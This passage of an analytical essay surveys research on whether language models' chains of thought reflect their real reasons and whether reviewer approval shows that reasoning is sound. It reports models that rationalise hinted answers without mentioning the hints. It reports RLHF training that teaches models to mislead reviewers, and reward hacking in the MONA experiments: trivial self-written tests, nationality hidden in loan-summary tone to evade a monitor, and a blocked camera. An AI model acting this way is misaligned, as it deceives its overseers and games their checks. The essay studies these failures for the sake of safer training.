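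The results on easy problems are hard to interpret because a model that resists a planted error may be either ignoring its working or checking it. A careful person who found a wrong number in their own notes would ignore or correct it, and we would not conclude that the notes had never mattered. Similarly, the model still has the question, so it can work out the step again. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell the two cases apart, because the share they classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they instructed the model that did the classifying. It was much clearer whether the model ended up with a wrong answer, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they read.

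Training can also change the result. A small DeepSeek model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model followed planted errors less often. If that was because it checked its work, the test would rate it as less dependent on its written reasoning even though it was reasoning better. Any test that plants an error has this problem. Researchers could reduce it by also removing the information the model could use to recompute the step.

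Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who monitors written reasoning, because on easy tasks the text carries little information about the answer, and on hard tasks an error spreads before anyone can step in. The claim about hard tasks seems overstated, because a reviewer who reads the solution before anyone acts on it still has time to find the error. The text is also more informative on hard problems, where reviewers need it most.

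### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Changing the written steps can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote down, so researchers test for one by adding something to the question and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B, and then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the written explanations never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models wrote justifications for whichever option they had picked.

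Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers analyzed a model's internal activity as it solved a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the analysis showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, but the addition, unlike the hinted derivation, may have been reliable.

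These cases help to separate four requirements that Barez and colleagues place on a faithful explanation:

- **Relevance.** Altering a step should be able to affect the conclusion.
- **Dependence.** The conclusion should come from the stated reasoning, and not from some other cause.
- **Completeness.** The explanation should include every critical cause.
- **Soundness.** The steps should meet the standards of good reasoning.

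They don't require a model to report every internal calculation, since a simplified account can still identify the causes that matter. They are also less strict about soundness, because an accurate account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. A reader deciding whether to endorse an argument can check its soundness directly, while the other three requirements concern the argument's relation to the answer.

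Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with six types of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a reference to how a grader would mark the question. The total of 41,832 runs is consistent with each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each type. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. Young measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in those cases.

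The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues, whose types of hint Young reused, had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. How developers trained a model predicted the rate better than its size did. Models also acknowledged more of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion (about 54%) than of those that made an answer look consistent with earlier ones (about 36%).

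Young's figures depend on how he classified acknowledgements. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and they hardly agreed on hints based on a user's opinion. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But final answers are also much shorter, so a model may leave out the hint along with most of its other working.

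Either way, a reader who sees only the final answer learns less about its basis. This matters for the most capable commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released the reasoning behind a proof of the unit distance problem in geometry as a rewritten summary, which two experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

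If a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, its stated reasons were not the whole basis for the answer, but they may still have contributed. A juror may have looked at the fingerprints and also been swayed by the defendant's face. If she cites only the fingerprints, her explanation is incomplete, though part of it may be true. A model that does mention a hint may still be wrong about its reasons. Hint tests are best at catching false or incomplete explanations, and a high score is weaker evidence that a model's stated reasons produced its answers.

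### Measuring dependence across a whole argument

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure basing across a whole chain of thought. They draw the chain as a graph and identify the support for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, it follows. They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the steps before it. They split the total dependence, *D*, into two parts:

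*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂.

*D*₂ is the dependence on a step's support, and *D*₁ is the extra dependence on earlier steps outside that support. The paper's measure of unfaithfulness is *D*₁/*D*, where *D* is the total dependence. If *D* is 8 units and *D*₁ is 2, the chain is 25% unfaithful.

They measure efficiency separately, as the share of the dependence that goes into steps leading to the answer. Suppose the pharmacy model writes that 40 boxes would fit on four pallets of ten, then never uses that fact. The remark may be a faithful inference from the number of boxes, but it is inefficient. If the remark changes the model's total, the answer is unfaithful, because pallets have no bearing on the number of tablets.

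Across mathematical problems and questions that require combining several facts, models tended to be more uncertain in their predictions when their reasoning was unfaithful. Neither faithfulness nor uncertainty had a strong or consistent relationship with whether the answer was right. This does not show that unfaithful reasoning is harmless, as a veritist might conclude, because a model can faithfully record mistaken reasoning, or remember the right answer and give unfaithful reasons for it. Liu, Zhang and Lei also trained models to be more faithful or more efficient without reducing their accuracy, so a developer need not give up right answers to get either.

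*D* counts only what the earlier steps add to the question. If a model can already predict the answer from the question alone, the steps add nothing, so the answer contributes zero to both *D*₁ and *D*₂. The measure would therefore not identify a step-skipping network as unfaithful on its final answer, although altering a step would immediately reveal the skipping. To find out whether the steps mattered, a developer would have to look at the size of the dependence as well as the proportion.

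### Explanations that are wrong about the world

A model may also act on a stated reason that is false. Chacón Sartori (2026) studied this in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, using two settings where a computer could measure the result. In one, a language model chose instructions for a compiler, the program that turns code into a form a machine can run, to make the code faster. In the other, it chose the settings for training a neural network. Each time, the model explained what it expected its choice to do, and Chacón Sartori checked whether the choice worked and whether the measurements changed as the model had predicted.

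| Task | Choice improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler test, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The code sped up by at most 1.3%, and the rate of cache misses stayed flat. In a training test, the model correctly worked out that a change of training method had made learning unstable. It tried to fix this by capping the size of the adjustments, but the error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

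Chacón Sartori thinks the difference depends on what the model can observe. A compiler's measurements show little about what the hardware is doing, so the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work for reasons it can't see. The measurements from a training run show the problem more directly, but not which remedy will work.

The experiments were small, with ten rounds in each trial. The gap between success and correct explanation differed by 61 percentage points between the two tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91. Chacón Sartori also estimates that his individual scores are uncertain by 10 to 15 points from chance variation. The two tasks differ in many ways besides what the model can observe, and he does not claim to have shown that observability causes the difference.

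He concludes that we should credit a system with understanding only if its explanations are coherent, match reality, and are the basis for what it does. His figures are better evidence about whether explanations match reality than about whether they are the basis for the choice. The model may have chosen that compiler instruction because it expected fewer cache misses. Its choice would then be based on its stated reason, but the reason would be false. This makes it more like Smith, whose false premise led him to a true conclusion, than like Miss Not, who ignored good evidence. To test whether the choice was based on the stated reason, a researcher would have to persuade the model that cache misses were irrelevant and see whether it made the same choice.

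### Whether the text means anything

Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that researchers should read chains of thought, which he calls "mumblings", as reasons at all. His working hypothesis is that a model approximately retrieves an answer from its training text, and that writing extra words makes a useful retrieval more likely, much as muttering related words can jog a person's memory. The words may look like an argument without being one. He also argues that, given how developers train language models, describing a solution step by step is harder for a model than guessing it, so it would be odd if the description came first.

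Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that support him. In 2025, his laboratory found that replacing correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote an invalid chain and reached the right answer. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. A 2025 study of leading open models found that 30% to 60% of their reasoning steps had little effect on their answers to maths questions, and that removing half the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

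The experiment with dots shows that a model may need to produce extra text because each token gives it another round of computation, whatever the text says. So if a model fails without a chain of thought, this does not show that it uses the reasons written there. Text that only provides extra computation is a cause of the answer but not a reason for it, like the tea drinker's belief that he saw Sylvia.

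These findings show that the content can be irrelevant, but not that it always is. Gemma followed altered steps to wrong answers on about two-fifths of the hard reasoning tests. If only the number of words had mattered, changing the steps' content should have made little difference.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a group of sceptical papers from 2025, including one in which Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed on some surprisingly simple problems. He attributed that result to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said, "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He also described OpenAI's model as "reasoning like a human would".

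This reply is partly fair. Most experiments in this area use small or older models, and the other researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings on small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. But Bubeck's claim is about whether models can solve the problems, and Kambhampati accepts that they increasingly can. A model could solve all of Apple's problems and still write text that had little to do with how it solved them. To answer Kambhampati, OpenAI would need to publish tests of whether its models' answers depend on what they write, and outsiders would need access to the raw text to repeat those tests.

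The philosopher David Chalmers takes a middle position in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that researchers work in the long term towards *thought logging*, a running record of the relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities in an AI system. He warns that a chain of thought, though already in sentences, is often inaccurate as a record and almost certainly incomplete. If a system doesn't normally use a chain of thought, one that it writes on request plays no part in its reasoning, so there is even less reason to expect it to be accurate.

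### Whether a reward can make a model right for the right reasons

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that developers cannot rely on rewards to produce a model whose answers come from its written reasons, though its main subject is norms. Its example is an email agent that must never disclose private messages. One version of the agent never does. Another keeps the messages private while someone is reviewing its traffic and discloses them when nobody is. Training records contain only reviewed behaviour, so the two agents look the same in those records.

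Some developers give a model written rules and train it to reason about them, hoping to make it "right for the right reasons". Baum, Binkytė and Jahn reply that reasoning about a rule is one more piece of behaviour that training scores. Applied to reasoning in general, the argument goes like this:

1. Training with rewards shapes a model only through the behaviour that developers score.
2. A chain of thought is part of that behaviour.
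3. A model that works from its written reasons can write the same text and give the same answers, wherever developers score them, as a model that reaches its answers some other way.
4. So the reward gives neither model an advantage over the other.

The step-skipping network shows that the third premise can be true. That network is indistinguishable from the stepwise one when the written working is correct. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to write faithful chains of thought. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that training on outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

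But the conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because a reward that gives two models the same score does not prevent either from developing. The networks trained on correct sums learned to use their working although the data did not require it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the argument, accepts this point. Its claims are about what training encodes and selects for, and it says that something like a genuine constraint might emerge inside a network without the reward having selected for it.

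Equal rewards don't guarantee equal training, either. *Norms at a Price* claims that if two models behave identically wherever developers score them, every update from that data will be the same. Their scores will be the same, but the changes to a network's weights also depend on how it produced the behaviour, so two networks with the same outputs can change differently. The expanded paper makes the safer claim that the training objective does not distinguish the two models.

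Developers can also score more kinds of behaviour. Baum and his co-authors distinguish their problem from ordinary gaps in training data, which developers can fill with more varied examples. Developers can't add examples of unobserved conduct, because they would have to observe it to score it. Most failures of reasoning are ordinary gaps, since new problems can show whether a model derives an answer or recalls it. The argument is therefore stronger against training for honesty than against training for arithmetic.

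It regains some force when the question contains everything needed for the answer. If developers change the question to 2 × 15 − 19 and the step to 30 − 19, the stepwise network and the step-skipping network both answer 11. Their answers differ only when the step is wrong for the question, and then rewarding the right answer favours the step-skipping network, which ignores the written step. Rewarding a network for following the wrong step would instead teach it to accept any mistake.

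A model can come to depend on its working when a problem is too hard to solve without it. The model then has to use the steps or fail, so a reward for right answers favours using them. This fits the results with harder sums and harder reasoning tasks, though imperfectly, since the model may need only the extra computation and not the content of the steps. Still, it gives developers a practical reason to train on problems near the limit of what a model can do, and to give less weight to tidy working on problems that the model could answer at once.

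Researchers could also look for evidence inside the model, as in the analysis that found Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribing how it does addition. In the expanded paper, Baum and colleagues warn that if researchers develop an internal test by comparing it with observed behaviour, the test inherits the limits of that behaviour. They also warn that if developers reward a model for passing the test, the model may learn to pass without acquiring the property the test was meant to detect. Researchers can also try a test on models with deliberately planted faults, but these may be easier to find than faults produced by training.

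Rewarding the written text may also change what a model writes without changing why it gives its answers. Developers can reduce this risk during training by hiding the chain of thought from whatever grades the answers. Training then pushes the text less toward pleasing a reader, though rewards for answers still affect it indirectly. But developers who do this can no longer reward good steps, so using process supervision to improve the written reasoning means losing some of its value as evidence.

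## Whether a reviewer's approval shows that reasoning is good

Developers who reward written reasoning steps use a human or machine reviewer and count a step as good when the reviewer approves it. Approval might be *evidence* that the reasoning is justified, as a positive test is evidence of an infection. Or approval might be what justification *consists in*, as a tennis ball is out, for the purposes of the match, because the umpire called it out. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises a question of the same form about whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

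### Two arguments that separate approval from justification

The argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The same pattern would show that some dogs lay eggs, since all dogs are animals and some animals lay eggs. Suppose a panel of reviewers approves the argument about roses. If approval is only evidence that reasoning is good, the panel made a mistake. If approval is what makes reasoning good, the argument was good, and a reviewer who objects later creates the flaw rather than finding it. That is hard to believe, because the argument had the same faulty pattern all along.

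Lean could accept a valid proof with a million steps that nobody can follow. If justification were the same thing as reviewers' approval, this proof would not justify its conclusion. If approval is instead evidence of justification, we learn little from its absence here, because no reviewer was in a position to judge.

The constitutive view is more plausible if the approval comes from an ideal reviewer like the one in Smithies's account, who would reject the argument about roses and follow the proof. But a real reviewer's approval is only evidence of what an ideal reviewer would say.

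*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) offers another way to avoid relying on particular reviewers. Loi contrasts two approaches to AI reasoning. The "Platonic" approach certifies correct reasoning from a privileged standpoint and by default ignores who is speaking, while the "Liberal" approach sets rules of inquiry that no participant could reasonably reject. Loi prefers the Liberal approach for testimony, but accepts the Platonic one where a reader can inspect the claim directly. Even the Liberal approach requires only that people be able to accept the rules, so one panel's verdict doesn't settle whether an argument is good.

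Loi also reports a preregistered study of AI systems as reviewers, which shows why one verdict should not settle whether reasoning is good. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 when it carried the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it carried the name of the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two names. If approval constituted justification, the strength of the national-security argument would depend on which group's name it carried.

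Loi doesn't think reviewers should always ignore the source. A group that argues against its usual position may lose something by doing so, which can be a reason to believe the group. But this bears on whether to trust the claim, not on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In the written assessments Loi examined, the systems sometimes combined the two questions in a single score.

### How strong the evidence is

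If approval is evidence, its strength depends on how often the reviewer approves sound reasoning and how often the reviewer approves flawed reasoning:

odds of soundness after approval = odds before × P(approval | sound) / P(approval | flawed).

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide data for estimating both rates outside school mathematics. They built five datasets of long solutions in which experts had checked the work and described the errors:

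- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 problems, mostly in mathematics, science and finance, each with a correct solution and a version with an error inserted at a known step.
- **Adversarial MedQA** has 319 medical exam questions with answers from GPT-4. The researchers chose them so that 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong.
- **CELS** has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. Experts judged every sentence.
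- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has 191 graduate-level science questions, with flawed solutions that experts tried to make convincing to non-experts.
- **Python650** has 648 programming problems, half of them with a subtle bug in the solution.

The table shows how often human experts approved sound and flawed work. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming half of the work is sound.

| Work reviewed | Approval rate for sound work | Approval rate for flawed work | Chance that approved work is sound |
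|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 99.1% | 2.2% | 98% |
| Sentences about surgery | 91.5% | 10.3% | 90% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 98.8% | 13.3% | 88% |
| Sentences about law | 96.4% | 18.4% | 84% |
| Answers to hard medical questions | 91.9% | 55.6% | 62% |

An expert's approval is therefore strong evidence for a program and weak evidence for an answer to a hard medical question. The programmers who checked the dataset had to support each verdict with test cases, so they checked results as well as reading. The medical questions were unusually hard, and the medical figures come from single clinicians, whereas the surgery figures come from a majority vote of three. The figures for surgery, Lojban and law also overstate reviewers' reliability, because they leave out the 16% to 20% of sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed.

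In the medical dataset, rejection was better evidence than approval. Under the same assumption, an answer that a clinician rejected had an 85% chance of being flawed. Which is better evidence depends on how strict the reviewer is. OpenAI's o3-mini approved only 55.5% of the sound solutions to the science questions and 4.2% of the flawed ones. Its approval would raise the chance that a solution was sound from 50% to 93%, while its rejection would raise the chance that it was flawed only to 68%.

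Recchia and colleagues tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025 as reviewers. The best of them did better than a single clinician on the medical questions, where o3-mini judged 84% of the answers correctly and the clinicians 58%. On Lojban, all five did clearly worse than the expert. Anthropic's Claude models were the best at explaining errors in legal arguments, and o3-mini was unusually poor at it. A reviewer's record in one field is therefore weak evidence of its reliability in another. Newer models would probably do better, but developers would still have to test them in each field.

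### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reviewer can also reject a bad argument without finding what is wrong with it. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged 70% of the solutions correctly and o3-mini 76%. But when the researchers asked for the first error in a flawed solution, GPT-4o's answer matched the experts' 41% of the time and o3-mini's 62%. Comparing only the verdicts would have made the two reviewers seem much more alike than they were.

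The hardest test for the models used arguments that gave the correct verdict on whether a program worked but contained an error in the reasoning. The best model, o3-mini, identified the expert's error in 23.6% of these arguments, and a human expert did so in 26.4%. On the wider set, which also included arguments with the wrong verdict, both did so in about 60%.

This is a serious weakness, because false positive solutions are the cases where supervising steps is supposed to help. The true weakness may be smaller than measured, since an argument can contain several errors and a reviewer got credit only for naming the one the expert named. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the low human score may also reflect ambiguity in the task. Still, both people and models seem to look less carefully for mistakes once they agree with the conclusion.

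### When training aims at approval

These error rates apply to work whose author was not trained to win the reviewer's approval. Such training can change the rates even if the reviewer stays the same. In an invented example, a reviewer approves 95% of sound arguments, 5% of clumsy bad ones and 70% of polished bad ones. If a tenth of a model's bad arguments are polished, the reviewer approves 11.5% of the bad arguments. If training raises the polished share to 80%, the reviewer approves 57%. When half of all the arguments are sound, this lowers the chance that an approved one is sound from 89% to 62.5%.

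*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward meant to stand in for human judgement. The models wrote programs and answered questions about long stories. People approved the models' work more often after the training, but it was hardly more often correct. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, which now came with more convincing arguments.

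Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later reported problems in the experiment's code. The reward model for the story questions was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The model being trained was given only a short extract, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they re-ran one version of the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter almost every time, which suggests that it was guessing.

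They then gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three original settings and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model and the original short extracts, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the missing text may not explain the whole original result.

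In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that shortened texts are common in training and that people with limited time can't check long articles either. The second point matters for endorsement, since reviewers often lack the time or the documents to check a claim. But this defense means the experiment shows what happens when reviewers can't see the evidence, so it is much weaker support for the claim that RLHF usually teaches models to mislead.

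Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A paid annotator with the right documents is harder to sway with flattery, but Loi's results suggest that other irrelevant features can still affect their verdict.

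### Rewarding what looks good in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses approval in a way that depends less on the reviewer being right. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, each of which looks harmless. An early step may set up a later one or interfere with how the developers measure success.

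Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. In state *s_i*, it favours the action *a_i* that maximises

*r*(*s_i*, *a_i*) + E[Σ γ^(*j*−*i*) *r*(*s_j*, *a_j*)],

where the sum runs over later steps *j*, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum with a reviewer's judgement:

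*r^I*(*s_i*, *a_i*) + *r^A*(*s_i*, *a_i*).

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward, and *r^A* is the reviewer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The model takes a step.
2. A reviewer forecasts how useful that step will be, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training adjusts the model's tendency to take that step, using only the forecast and the immediate reward.
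4. The model takes the next step, whose reward has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

Suppose a model must write tests for a program and then write the program, earning up to one point for each. The reviewer checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover enough cases. Thorough tests earn 0.9, and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests also earn 0.9, and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the program's score out of the reward for writing the tests, so the tests earn 0.9 either way and the model gains nothing by making them easy.

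Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write simple, technically correct tests, then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In a second environment, the same language model decided on loan applications. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, with a monitor penalising any mention of it, and then decide from the rewritten text alone. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income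 ratio, but that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. The monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model's performance did not change, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

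Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the reviewer's judgement of the current step, for example by making a bad action look promising. MONA therefore doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user or writing a program that looks up the expected test outputs. It also doesn't rule out longer hacks that a model learned elsewhere, because it only stops this part of training from rewarding them.

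### Why the forecast must not use the result

The method depends on the reviewer judging a step without learning how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The reviewer asks whether the step would help the reviewer finish the task.
2. The reviewer predicts how useful the step will be if the model continues.
3. A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
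4. The reviewer completes the task in a simulation and scores the step by the result.
5. The model completes the task in a simulation, and the reviewer scores the step by the result.
6. The model completes the real task, and the reviewer scores the step by the rewards that followed.

The last option brings back ordinary reinforcement learning, because the approval then equals the sum of later rewards that MONA removed. Even the third option can reward a hack. Traders in a prediction market might notice an applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary and forecast a high reward, without pointing out that nobody wanted the model to use nationality.

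The researchers tested something like the fourth option on loan decisions. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as approval of the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the hack returned. Step scores estimated from outcomes have the same problem.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked DeepMind's released results for Camera Dropbox only. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and exact approval, it never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it isn't an independent repetition of the full experiment.

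Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned one, built from two small models that predicted intended and hacking behaviour. The best reported version produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack, so the result can't show that learned approval is safe. The learned reviewer also had to recognise hacking, while MONA is meant for cases where the reviewer can't.

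### What the approval is for

MONA rewards a step for looking good in foresight, so the spectator who wrongly predicted defeat would be rewarded. But MONA's protection against hacking doesn't come from the reviewer's good judgement. In the programming environment, the reviewer ignored whether the tests covered enough cases, and the method still worked because the model had no reason to exploit the omission. The reviewer does need good judgement to guide the model towards useful steps. Poor guidance may explain Heath's 11.9%, though the short training run could also explain it.

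A veritist can support MONA when measured success and real success differ. The MONA model wrote more working programs than the outcome-trained model, although it scored lower on the tests it had written itself. When the measure is reliable, a veritist should prefer outcome training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in one game with the help of a move that baffled experts. They think MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because no reviewer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend the method for the models of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct.

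A process reliabilist should treat approval as a method and ask for its success rate in each field and for each kind of error. Developers would have to measure that rate again after training, because the model may have learned which errors the reviewer misses. On the approved-list account, a reviewer's sense of what works also comes from past results, so MONA excludes only the result of the step under review. If developers kept telling the reviewer how the model's plans had turned out, plans that only seemed to succeed could probably earn approval again, though more slowly.

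Internalists will like MONA's focus on what a reasoner could know at the time, and Ought's case for supervising steps for similar reasons. But MONA uses the reviewer's perspective rather than the thinker's, which is the one internalists care about. A model that understands more than its reviewer may have excellent reasons for a step and get no reward for it. A developer may accept this for the sake of safety, but should not conclude that the rejected reasoning was bad.

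Approval is less useful to those who want an answer to be right because of its reasoning. The loan summaries gave acceptable-looking reasons, but the decision depended on something the text concealed. Approving such a summary would not have revealed this, and the earlier argument about rewards and reasons suggests that rewarding it would not have made the stated reasons the real ones. MONA removed one incentive to conceal the real basis of a decision, but the researchers learned what each model's decisions depended on by swapping the nationalities, not by approving the summaries.
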